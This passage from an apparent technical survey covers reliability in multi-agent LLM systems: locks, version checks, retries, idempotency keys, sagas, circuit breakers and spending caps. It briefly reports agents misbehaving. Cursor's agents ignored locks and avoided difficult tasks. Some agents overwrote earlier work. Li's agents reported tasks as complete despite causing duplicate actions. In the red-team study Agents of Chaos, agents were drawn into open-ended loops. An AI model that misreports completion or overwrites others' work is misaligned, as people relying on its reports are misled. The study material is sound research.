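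A slow agent is the closest these experiments came to a fault. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not make any agent crash or return false results to see whether its teammates could recover, so the study does not show whether classical fault-tolerance methods work for such teams. They leave that question to future work.

### Locks, leases and version checks

Suppose agents A and B both read version 7 of a file. A adds a function and saves the file as version 8. B, still working from version 7, then fixes a bug and saves the whole file, which deletes A's function. Locks, leases and version checks are three ways to prevent such lost updates.

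A *lock* prevents this by making B wait. A gets a lock on the file from a lock manager, reads, edits and saves the file, then releases the lock. B can get the lock only after A releases it, so the file B reads includes A's function. B must get the lock before reading, because if it got the lock just before saving, it would still be working from version 7. But if A crashes while holding the lock, B waits forever.

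A *lease* is a lock that expires. The manager might grant A the file for 60 seconds, and A has to renew the lease while it works. If A crashes, the renewals stop and B gets the file a minute later. But if A was only slow, it may save its work after B has taken over. To prevent this, the manager can number the leases in order, and the storage system can reject any save with a lower lease number than an earlier save. Choosing the length of a lease is as hard for LLM agents as choosing a time-out.

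*Optimistic concurrency control*, which H. T. Kung and John Robinson described in 1981, uses no locks while agents work. A and B both read version 7 of the file and note the number. When A finishes, it asks the storage system to save its work only if the file is still at version 7. The system checks and saves in one indivisible step, and the file becomes version 8. B's request then fails because it also names version 7, so B has to read version 8 and redo its edit. No agent waits for another, even one that has crashed. Because agents have to redo work after a conflict, the method suits jobs where conflicts are rare.

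### Large coding runs at Cursor and Anthropic

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried both methods on teams of coding agents. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that the agents had equal status and were supposed to lock a shared file before claiming tasks in it. Agents sometimes held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or failed while holding it. They also tried to acquire locks they already had and changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin added in *Towards self-driving codebases* the following month that more prompting did not help.

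Optimistic concurrency control was simpler and more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, which no rule about file access can fix. Cursor eventually solved this with a hierarchy in which planner agents create tasks and worker agents carry them out in their own copies of the repository. Hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, though Fortune (2026) described the result as buggy and incomplete.

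Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Allowing a small, steady number of errors let the agents keep working, but the code then had to be cleaned up before any release.

Locks worked better in a run at Anthropic, which Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in February 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, for just under $20,000. They shared a repository through Git, a program for tracking and merging changes to code. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after it to the repository. These files worked as locks because Git checks each upload and accepts it only if it builds on the latest shared version. If two agents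 claimed the same task at once, the second upload failed and that agent had to choose another task.

Git enforced these claims, whereas Cursor's agents could ignore the lock. Each claim covered a single task instead of a file that every agent needed, and an agent whose claim failed could move on to other work without waiting. However, Carlini describes no time limit on claims, so an agent that died would leave its task claimed, and one agent did accidentally kill the program running it.

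Claiming tasks did not help once the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, because there was only one task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. In terms of Amdahl's law, p, the share of the work that could be done in parallel, had fallen to almost zero. Carlini raised it again with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug had to involve the files built by the new compiler, and the script could narrow it down further. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

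### Why long thinking times are expensive

A database usually holds a lock for milliseconds, but an LLM agent may think for minutes between reading a file and changing it. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how this delay affects the classical methods by giving pairs of agents office and server-maintenance tasks chosen to conflict. A run counted as correct if it ended in the same state as running the agents one after the other, in either order. Without coordination, the pairs finished about 1.5 times as fast as two agents working in turn, but only 13% of the runs were correct.

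With locks, the pairs were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working in turn. Agents tend to read widely at the start, so each soon held a lock on something the other needed to change, causing an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run. Optimistic concurrency control was 0.93 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers bill for. Conflicts forced an agent to restart its whole task an average of 0.95 times per run.

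Lyu and colleagues' own system relies on agents to judge whether a change matters, which an ordinary database program cannot do. In one task, an agent was replacing a faulty software version on several services while another set up a trial copy of one of them, using the faulty version. When the system notified the second agent of the replacement, that agent corrected the one setting and kept the rest of its work. On average, pairs using the system were 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn. The weak point is the agents' judgement. In five of 100 runs, an agent wrongly dismissed a change as irrelevant.

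A less ambitious fix is to reject one edit instead of restarting the whole task. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a save fails if any file the agent has read has since changed. The agent then receives the current text, a list of changes and a short reservation on the file, similar to a lease, so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's edits. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents using this system passed an average of 82.5% of the tests for each program, compared with 63.8% for agents that worked in separate copies and merged them at the end, and 66.4% for a single agent. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the system also beat separate copies but scored slightly lower than a single agent on this measure.

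Making a team of agents more reliable can also reduce the parallelism that is the reason for using a team. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system that checks which files agents intend to change before they write. The paper reports that the system raised success on pairs of conflicting tasks from 3 of 45 runs to 27, the same number as when agents always took turns. The system had made the agents take turns in all 45 of those runs, and in 42 of 45 runs on pairs labelled as free of conflict.

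### Edits that merge cleanly but do not fit together

A version check can detect that a file has changed, but not whether two pieces of code work together. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example with two agents working on a shop's price service. One adds a cache that keeps recently used prices in memory, and changes the existing update function to clear the old price from it. The other adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, customers may still see 100, because the function doesn't clear the old price from the cache.

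Which conflicts a check detects depends on what it compares:

| Conflict | Git merge of separate copies | Version check on the file being saved | Version check on every file the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents change the same lines | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An agent calls a function that a teammate has renamed in another file since the agent read it | Missed | Missed | Detected |
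| An agent adds a price cache after a teammate has put a bulk update in a new file | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Two agents write new files that expect different data formats | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The renamed function is a *stale read*, a decision based on information that is no longer current. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures attributed to poor communication between agents are stale reads, and that classical methods can catch them. The price cache is harder to catch because the agent that adds it has never read the new file, so none of the versions that agent depends on have changed. Databases have a similar problem with *phantoms*, records that appear after a program has searched for all records of some type. A database can prevent phantoms by locking the search condition, such as "all orders from March". A condition that covers every piece of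 code that might ever change a price is much harder to write.

It is unclear how common such conflicts are in practice. In tasks that Xia, Wu and Park constructed around real functions from Django, a widely used web framework, 97% of runs failed after a clean merge. But when they tested agents on 417 pairs of changes from Django's actual history, only one of 834 runs had such a failure. Human developers had already reviewed those changes and probably made them compatible, so the true rate for unreviewed work could lie anywhere in between. *CodeCRDT* (2025) reports no merge failures with its system, which merges agents' edits automatically as they type, but estimates from a sample of 60 runs that 5–10% contained conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations.

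Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied pairs of agents working for different developers. On tasks where the two pieces of code had to work together, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that knew both requests succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 57% for two agents unaware of each other. In 53% of the failures on these tasks, the code merged cleanly but the two halves disagreed on a name, a function's inputs or a data format. On tasks that required incompatible changes to the same code, the single agent succeeded 62% of the time and the two agents 16%. Those failures were easier to notice, since most involved a Git conflict.

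Letting the agents message each other helped only somewhat, with the best arrangement raising success to 77% on the first type of task and 32% on the second. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CooperBench* that messages between agents substantially reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate.

Cursor met the same problem on a larger scale when its agents rebuilt the database program SQLite. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published in July 2026, Lin calls it "split-brain design", in which two planners unaware of each other build the same thing in different ways. One run produced three separate SQL packages. In the redesigned system, only one planner decides each design question, and planners record their decisions in shared documents. Code that relies on a decision must contain a reference to it, which the compiler checks, so an ordinary program can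 detect some disagreements about design. A neutral agent also resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. With the same model, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and the new one fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Cursor changed many things at once, so these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

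Taking turns is a simpler remedy for small teams. In Mediratta and colleagues' study, success rose to 77% and 54% on the two types of task when the second agent started from the first one's finished code, and this used about as many tokens as working in parallel. Some agents still overwrote their predecessor's work, and showing them the history of edits raised the share of handoffs with overwriting from 15% to 30%. Agents that saw who had made an edit often compared it with their own instructions and replaced it because they took it for a mistake. Without the history, agents sometimes took their predecessor's code for part of the original program and built on it.

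## Interrupted actions: retries, duplicates and recovery

Git can restore a file that a coding agent has overwritten, because it keeps earlier versions. Many actions outside a repository can't be undone this way. If an agent adds a comment to a customer's support ticket and gets no reply from the ticket system, it can't tell whether the comment was added, just as the web shop's order server can't tell whether a payment went through when the payment server doesn't answer. The request may also still be in a queue, in which case the comment will appear a minute later.

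The ticket may end up with two comments if the agent sends the request again, or none if it moves on. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a third mistake, undoing an action that never happened, such as refunding a payment that did not go through. Waiting avoids all three mistakes but leaves the job unfinished.

### The classical remedies

A *write-ahead log* is a file in which a program records what it is about to do before doing it. After a crash, a database reads its log and either completes or reverses every unfinished change. An agent's software can similarly write "add comment to ticket 4182" in a log, send the request, and write "done" when the reply arrives. If it crashes between the two entries, the log shows that the software intended to add the comment but not whether the ticket system added it. A database avoids this problem because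 it controls both the log and the data. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents from a log, notes that acting on an outside system and recording the result are still separate operations, so a crash can happen between them.

A *request identifier*, also called an idempotency key, makes it safe to send a request twice. The sender attaches a unique code to the request, and the receiving system stores the code with the result. If the same code arrives again, the system returns the stored result without repeating the action. This works only if the receiving system supports such identifiers, and only while it keeps the codes.

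Some actions need no identifier because they are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not.

*Reconciliation* means checking with the target system what actually happened. The agent looks at the ticket and sends the comment again only if it is missing. This fails if the first request is still on its way, because the agent finds no comment, sends another, and then both arrive. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. For example, to guarantee that the job is finished within ten minutes even when the first request is lost, an agent must send a second request within that time. If the first request is instead delayed by eleven minutes, the agent sees exactly the same things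 during the first ten, so it also sends a second request, and both take effect. Fischer and colleagues' theorem rests on the same difficulty of distinguishing a delay from a failure.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to run long database jobs without holding up other work for a long time. A saga splits the job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction that makes up for it. If the job can't be completed, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps already done. This is not enough in an example from Trofimov and Novikov, where an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the trip and gets a refund for the hotel but not the flight.

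### What each remedy contributes

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) measured what happens when an agent's software lacks some of these remedies. The software carried out three kinds of action on a simulated target system: adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another. Xu injected ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after an action took effect, lost replies, repeated requests and failed disk writes. A separate database recorded every effect on the target, so Xu could compare the software's own records with what had happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux.

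The full design had a *ledger* (a durable record of each action, started before the action and completed after it), request identifiers that the target checked, and reconciliation after a crash. Xu also tested three simpler designs with none of these, and the full design with one part removed. The table gives the results, which were the same on both platforms. An effect is *orphaned* if the target carried out the action but the software has no record of its completion. The totals differ because each measure applies to different faults.

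| Design | Repeated effects | Orphaned effects | Outcome still unclear after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each simpler design | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Full design | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Full design without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Full design without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, request identifiers still prevented all duplicate actions, but whenever a crash came after an action had taken effect, the software could not tell whether the action had happened. Without the ledger, the software recovered correctly in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full design.

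In a follow-up experiment with lost and delayed replies, each of the simpler designs repeated every alert and every ticket update but none of the case changes. The target accepted a case change only if the case was in the expected state, so it refused the second request. A condition like this prevents duplicate changes even when the sender retries without checking whether the first request succeeded.

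The full design handled only about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. This probably matters less for agents than for a database, because model calls often take several seconds. On Windows, the full design raised the median delay by about 0.09 seconds, though the slowest 5% of operations took at least 1.3 seconds longer. In a test of Meta's logging system for agents, *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), an agent writing and running a small program spent most of its time on model calls and little on logging.

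A more serious drawback is that the full design does not mark an action as complete unless it can save evidence of it, which gives up liveness to preserve safety. When Xu made saving the evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests. All the trials reused 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases, and the two platforms ran the same program on the same inputs. The mechanisms worked as intended in one program, but the results give little indication of how often they would fail in practice.

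### A restarted agent that rewords its request

Xu collected the model responses before the trials and replayed them, so a retry always had the same content as the original request. An agent that restarts after a crash may instead call the model again and get a different response. The duplicate check could then miss the retry, because Xu's software computes each request identifier by hashing the action's own identifier together with its content, and changing even one letter of the content gives a different request identifier.

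Suppose an agent sends the comment "Customer unable to log in since Monday", and the software computes the code 7f3a from its text. The ticket system adds the comment, but the agent's computer crashes before the reply arrives. The agent restarts from a state saved a few steps earlier and calls the model again, and the model writes "Login failing since Monday, customer reports". The code for this text is c91e. The ticket system has never received that code, so it adds a second comment.

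The ledger might still prevent the duplicate if the software gives the reworded request the same action identifier as before, because the software will then find an unfinished action in the ledger and can check the ticket. But a restarted agent may also divide the work into different steps, and then the action identifiers may not match either. This is an inference from the design, since none of Xu's trials included a reworded request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a design with the same weakness, since it also hashes the content. It includes the time interval in which the agent sends the request in the hash, so even an identical retry gets a new code if it falls into the next interval.

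Agents often act differently after a restart. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated the first part of an agent's run almost exactly and then let the agent continue. Even with the same model, the new actions differed from the originals by an average of 0.09 to 0.72, depending on the setting, where 0 means identical.

A small experiment comes close to testing the inference directly. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Qwen3-32B transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by a reference code. They then restored the agent to a state saved just before the transfer. The agent made up a new code and paid again in all 10 trials, while 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates. They also found reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls and resent emails, in all 12 agent frameworks they examined.

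The experiment confirms that a restored agent can get past a duplicate check, but it doesn't show that rewording is the cause. The agent was supposed to invent a random code, and an ordinary program restored to the same point would also have drawn a new one. Rewording still needs to be tested with software that computes the code from text the model rewrites.

Agents that do not restart seem to handle identifiers much better. Li tested nine models on six simulated services in 25,930 runs. In one set of runs, every action that was not already safe to repeat accepted a request identifier, and the first request was delayed but not lost. None of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. Agents made up a new identifier for only two retries, and both caused duplicates. More often, agents sent the first request without an identifier, and 68% of the 56 retries after such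 requests caused a duplicate. These agents could still see their first attempt in the conversation, but an agent loses that record when it goes back to an earlier state.

A misleading label can keep some models from retrying with the original identifier, even when it is in view. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original identifier and a second one that offered no protection. Luna retried with the original in only 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the second one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the original every time.

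### Recording what the model wrote

The software can close this gap by saving the model's output, with the exact request and its identifier, before sending the request. If it crashes before the save, nothing has been sent, and if it crashes afterwards, it restarts and sends the stored request without calling the model again, so the identifier matches. *LogAct* saves every model output before acting on it, so the agent's decisions can be reconstructed exactly. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents, replayed six recorded failures from such a record, and each gave the same result in all 20 repetitions.

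A record helps less when an agent goes back to try something else. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent return to an earlier state, restore its files and choose a different approach. It takes earlier model outputs from the log, but it cannot undo calls to outside services. If the agent then writes another comment on the ticket, that comment may be a repeat of the earlier one or a new one that the customer needs, and comparing hashes cannot show which it is.

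One way to tell a retry from a new request is to compute the identifier from selected fields only. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that do this. A ticket's identifier could depend on the customer and the product but not on the description, so rewording the description wouldn't change it. But if the same customer reports another problem with the same product that day, the tool may treat the new ticket as a duplicate and never create it.

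Zheng and colleagues propose having a language model compare each new request with the logged ones. If two requests mean the same thing, the software returns the old result. Otherwise, it blocks the new request until someone confirms that it is new. They have not built this, and the model could make mistakes. Keeping the old identifier while changing the text is safer, at least with a system like the payment company Stripe's, which rejects a known identifier that arrives with different content. The agent then gets an error instead of a second charge, but it still has to find out what happened to the first request.

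These experiments all tested single agents, but in a collective a different agent may retry the action. If an orchestrator reassigns a task because the first agent has stopped responding, the replacement has neither the first agent's wording nor its identifier. MapReduce can safely run a second copy of a slow task because each task only produces output files. For actions on outside systems, the orchestrator could issue an identifier with each task, so that any agent working on the task would use the same one.

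### Better models and broken tools

Li's results suggest that better models help with some of these faults and hardly with others. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked before retrying and caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker ones. When the request was still on its way, the strong models caused duplicates in 56% of runs, because checking too early finds nothing. When the network delivered a request twice, they caused duplicates in 74% of runs. No error appears in that case, so the only protection is an identifier sent in advance.

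Waiting longer before checking works if the delay is short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes achieved 99% exactly-once success, meaning every required action happened and none happened twice. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour achieved only 84%. Letting every action accept an identifier reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4% overall, because the agents nearly always used identifiers when they could.

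Being able to check an action's result sometimes made duplicates more likely. Actions whose results the agents could not look up led to duplicates in 13% of runs, compared with about 30% for non-idempotent actions whose results they could look up. The agents usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check, but they trusted the answer from a check even if it came too early.

Many programs automatically resend a failed request without informing the model, which lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. These retries can also overload a service that is already struggling.

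Most of this suggests fixing the tools rather than the agents, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, offers little help. Developers can label a tool as idempotent, but MCP's standard labels cannot specify a request identifier or a way to look up an action's outcome. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found that 26% had none of the standard labels.

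In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether larger models cope better when tools break. To make the faults realistic, they collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and had GPT-4o classify the problems that users reported. Most were error messages that would recur until somebody fixed the tool. They then placed a program between agents and their tools to produce the same mix of errors, wrong values, delays and missing replies.

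They ran 25 tasks on two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs. The faults reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96). It also completed slightly fewer tasks under faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%, though this difference could be due to chance.

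This is weak evidence about larger models. Both models come from one family and are far behind the best models of late 2026, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest effect in either direction. More than 99% of the injected faults were permanent, so retrying was almost never useful. The study therefore measures how well agents work around broken tools, while Li's measures how well they recover from interrupted actions. In Li's study, stronger models clearly did better as long as checking could reveal what had happened.

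An earlier test, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), also found no benefit from a more expensive model. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was about equally reliable. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Sagas assume that every step has a compensating step, but many actions people want agents to take have none. An agent can't take back an email once somebody has read it. If it sends a customer list to the wrong company, deleting the original doesn't remove the company's copy. Even an action that looks reversible may have irreversible consequences. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier that acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't undo what the supplier has already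 done.

There is no sign that agents take more care with irreversible actions, such as sending an email. After an unclear result, Li's agents repeated irreversible actions without checking whether the first attempt had worked in 9.6% of runs, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be chance, but more care would have made the rate for irreversible actions lower. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent also reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a duplicate.

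Compensation adds risks when a language model has to work out how to do it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system that relied on prompts to choose both the compensating action and its inputs, because the model may invent either. If it refunded the wrong customer, for example, there would be two errors to correct. It is safer for the developer to specify the compensating action in advance and have that action check that the original one took place.

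An action with no compensating step can only be controlled before it happens. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable ones, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Trofimov and Novikov recommend provisional steps where a service offers them. In their travel example, the agent could have asked for both prices first, or placed a self-expiring hold on the flight. Some tasks do not allow this; an agent negotiating a price, for example, has to make an offer to learn how the other side will respond.

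## Runaway loops and the limits of circuit breakers

Automatic retries can bring down a service that would have survived the original fault. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second and rejects the rest. The front end, the program that passes on users' requests, sends 10,100. The server rejects 100 of them, and a second later the front end sends those again along with the next 10,100. The server now rejects 200, then 300, and so on. This *retry storm* may crash the server and push its load onto other servers. Even if users' requests fall to 9,000 per second, the overload can persist, because rejecting requests also takes work.

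Retries in several layers of software multiply. If three layers each try a request up to four times, one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. Google advises retrying in only one layer, waiting a random and increasing time between attempts, and limiting retries across a whole server, for example to 60 per minute.

### How a circuit breaker works

A *circuit breaker* is a small program that sits between a caller and a service. It stops calls after repeated errors and later tests whether the service has recovered. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the software designer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the idea. The breaker has three states. As in electrical wiring, "closed" means that calls get through.

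- *Closed*: The breaker passes on every call and keeps track of failures. When they reach a threshold, it opens.
- *Open*: The breaker answers every call with an immediate error and does not contact the service. It also starts a timer, which, as Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains, gives the service time to recover.
- *Half-open*: When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and resets its count. If the call fails, the breaker opens again and restarts the timer.

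The threshold can be a number of consecutive failures or the share of recent calls that failed. According to Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*, a breaker in Netflix's widely used Hystrix library opens by default when more than half the calls in a ten-second window fail, provided the window contains at least about 20 calls.

In Google's example, the server would be rejecting half of all requests after about 100 seconds. A front-end circuit breaker with a 50% failure threshold would open at that point. Retries would fail in the front end without reaching the server, so the server could clear its backlog. If users were still sending 10,100 requests per second when the breaker closed, the retry storm would start again, because the breaker would not have increased the server's capacity.

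### Loops on record

LLM agents can also loop endlessly, though often for other reasons. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, access to Discord, and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In one case study, a user who did not own the agents tried four times to draw two of them, Ash and Flux, into a loop. Both ran on the open model Kimi K2.5.

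In the first attempt, the user asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. In the second, the user asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so that every check caused a change. Ash started two background scripts without stopping conditions and reported "Setup Complete!" When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources, but left both scripts running.

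In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux. It recognized the mistake after about six minutes and ended the exchange. In the fourth, the user told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash.

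The long loop used 60,000 tokens, which would cost 60 cents at $10 per million. The experiment shows that nothing in the software ended an open-ended instruction, even one from somebody other than the owner. It does not show that agents often fall into such loops by themselves, because these agents were doing what the user had told them to do. The incident that inspired the case study was a false alarm. The owner had shut down an agent to end what looked like an infinite loop, but a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

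A company called GetOnStack has told a widely repeated story about a much more expensive loop. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), which summarises the company's own account, one agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and this continued for 11 days before anyone noticed. GetOnStack put the cost at $47,000, but the weekly costs in the summary add up to only about $25,700, and the account also promotes the company's product for preventing such loops. Such a loop is plausible, but the $47,000 figure is poor evidence of what loops cost.

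Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, offers better documentation. The catalogue contains 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to April 2026 in which agents used more money or tokens than intended, each with a quoted report from GitHub, the site where most open-source developers share code and discuss bugs. Another 47 entries are mainly requests for spending controls and developers' admissions that a framework lacks them. Khan sorts all 110 entries by mechanism. The largest groups are:

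- retry loops (27 entries)
- costs that users could not see or track properly (22)
- prompts that grow as an agent works (13)
- excessive storage use (13)
- frameworks without an overall spending limit (12)
- agents that delegate work to other agents, which together overspend (11)

The largest reported loss was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that compresses long conversations. In another incident, a component that only observed other agents used up to two million tokens in a single call.

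The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects with reports of them. The size of each group is also uncertain, because two people who independently sorted the entries by mechanism agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.44).

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) cites the 63 incidents as examples of agents using up resources without any error signal. That description seems too broad, because a retry loop often starts when a call keeps failing, and a circuit breaker can count those failures. The conversation between Ash and Flux, however, produced no failed calls for a breaker to count.

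### A livelock without a faulty component

Every model call in that conversation succeeded, and every message was well formed and answered the one before it. An engineer inspecting either agent alone would find no fault. The failure exists only in the exchange, which makes it a livelock, like the two people in the corridor who keep stepping aside for each other.

Calling it a livelock requires some idea of what counts as progress. In a computer network, engineers can define progress precisely, for example as the delivery of a data packet. Ash and Flux spent their nine days producing a set of rules for coordinating agents, but nobody had asked for it. Ash's two scripts would run forever even if no other component existed, so they are programs without a stopping rule rather than a livelock.

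Suppose a circuit breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 calls have failed. If an agent keeps calling a broken search tool, ten time-outs are enough to open the breaker. Now suppose agents A and B have to write a sales report. A asks which regions to cover, B asks which regions A has data for, and A asks which of those B would prefer. They could exchange 20,000 messages like this without opening the breaker, because each message gets a reply and so counts as a successful call.

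Ordinary network trouble would not open the breaker either. If 5% of calls failed at random, the chance of ten or more failures in any given 20 calls would be about one in 90 million. A breaker also stays closed when a tool returns wrong data in a valid format, or when an agent falsely reports success.

Another problem is that Hystrix's default settings suit web services, which receive many requests per second. If A and B take ten seconds per reply, only one or two calls fall into each ten-second window, which is too few to trip the breaker even if every call fails. A breaker for agents needs a longer window or a limit on consecutive failures.

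While the breaker stays closed, the cost per message rises, because the model usually processes the whole conversation again for each reply. If every message has 200 tokens, the nth call processes 200n tokens, and the first n calls together process

200 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 100n(n + 1)

This comes to about 1 million tokens for 100 messages and about 100 million for 1,000. At $1 per million tokens, ten times as many messages cost a hundred times as much, $100 instead of $1. Discounts for text the model has already processed would reduce both amounts.

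### Step limits, spending caps and progress checks

A stopping rule can't detect such a loop from errors, so it has to measure something else. The table applies four rules to the sales report conversation, assuming the same message length and price as before.

| Rule | When it stops the conversation | What it misses | What it may cut off wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker: half of the last 20 calls fail | Never | Any loop without errors | Calls to a service that has just recovered |
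| Step limit: 50 messages | After message 50 | A few very expensive steps | A long task that needs 51 messages |
| Spending cap: $5 | After about 220 messages | A cheap loop, for weeks | An expensive task that is nearly finished |
| Progress check: no new text in the report for ten messages | After message 10 | A loop that keeps adding useless text | Careful preparation before any writing |

Step limits are easy to set, but they control spending badly because steps vary widely in cost. Khan ran a retry loop on several models with a spending cap of about half a cent. The step or turn limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen allowed overshoots of up to 1,395% of the cap. Tools that tracked spending did better, but they checked the total only after each call returned, so they let through one call too many.

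Before each call, Khan's own program reserves a high estimate of the call's cost, and it refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. With a cap of two cents, it stayed within budget in all 30 runs, while each of five existing tools overshot in all 30. A four-line counter that used the same estimates also never overshot in Khan's single-agent test, so the benefit comes from checking before the call.

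The default estimates are cautious and reserve four to six times the actual cost. A call that fits within the budget might therefore be refused, although this did not happen in 160 test runs. The estimate can also be too low for models that bill for hidden reasoning, because the limit on output length does not cover that reasoning. For such models, Khan recommends that developers rely mainly on the provider's own reasoning limits.

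Collectives add a familiar concurrency problem. If two agents both read that $5 is left and each then spends $4, they exceed the budget even though each checked it. The cause is stale information, as it was for the broken code in shared repositories. When Khan reproduced the problem, spending exceeded an unprotected shared budget in all 30 runs, but never did with a lock around the check and the deduction. Another remedy is to split the budget before delegating, so that each agent can spend only its own part. Khan's Rust program does this, and code in which an agent copies its budget or spends it after giving it away will not compile.

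Any fixed limit will stop some legitimate work. The catalogue includes an example from the documentation of Pydantic AI, an agent framework, that failed because it hit its own default token limit. If the software simply stops when it reaches a limit, the user pays for the work and may get nothing. A maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK, another framework, admitted of runs that reach a limit, "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

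A progress check would reduce the money wasted on a loop, but someone has to define progress. A ban on repeated steps would also stop many of the successful runs in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*. Checking for new output is also unreliable, because it would have counted the rules that Ash and Flux wrote as progress. A progress check works best where a program can measure the result, such as by counting the tests that a piece of code passes. Even then, an agent may need a long time to understand a difficult bug before another test passes.

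Agents cannot be relied on to stop on their own. In another case study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to ignore a message. A stopping rule therefore belongs in the software that runs the agents, where it works regardless of what they write.

### Breakers at handoffs

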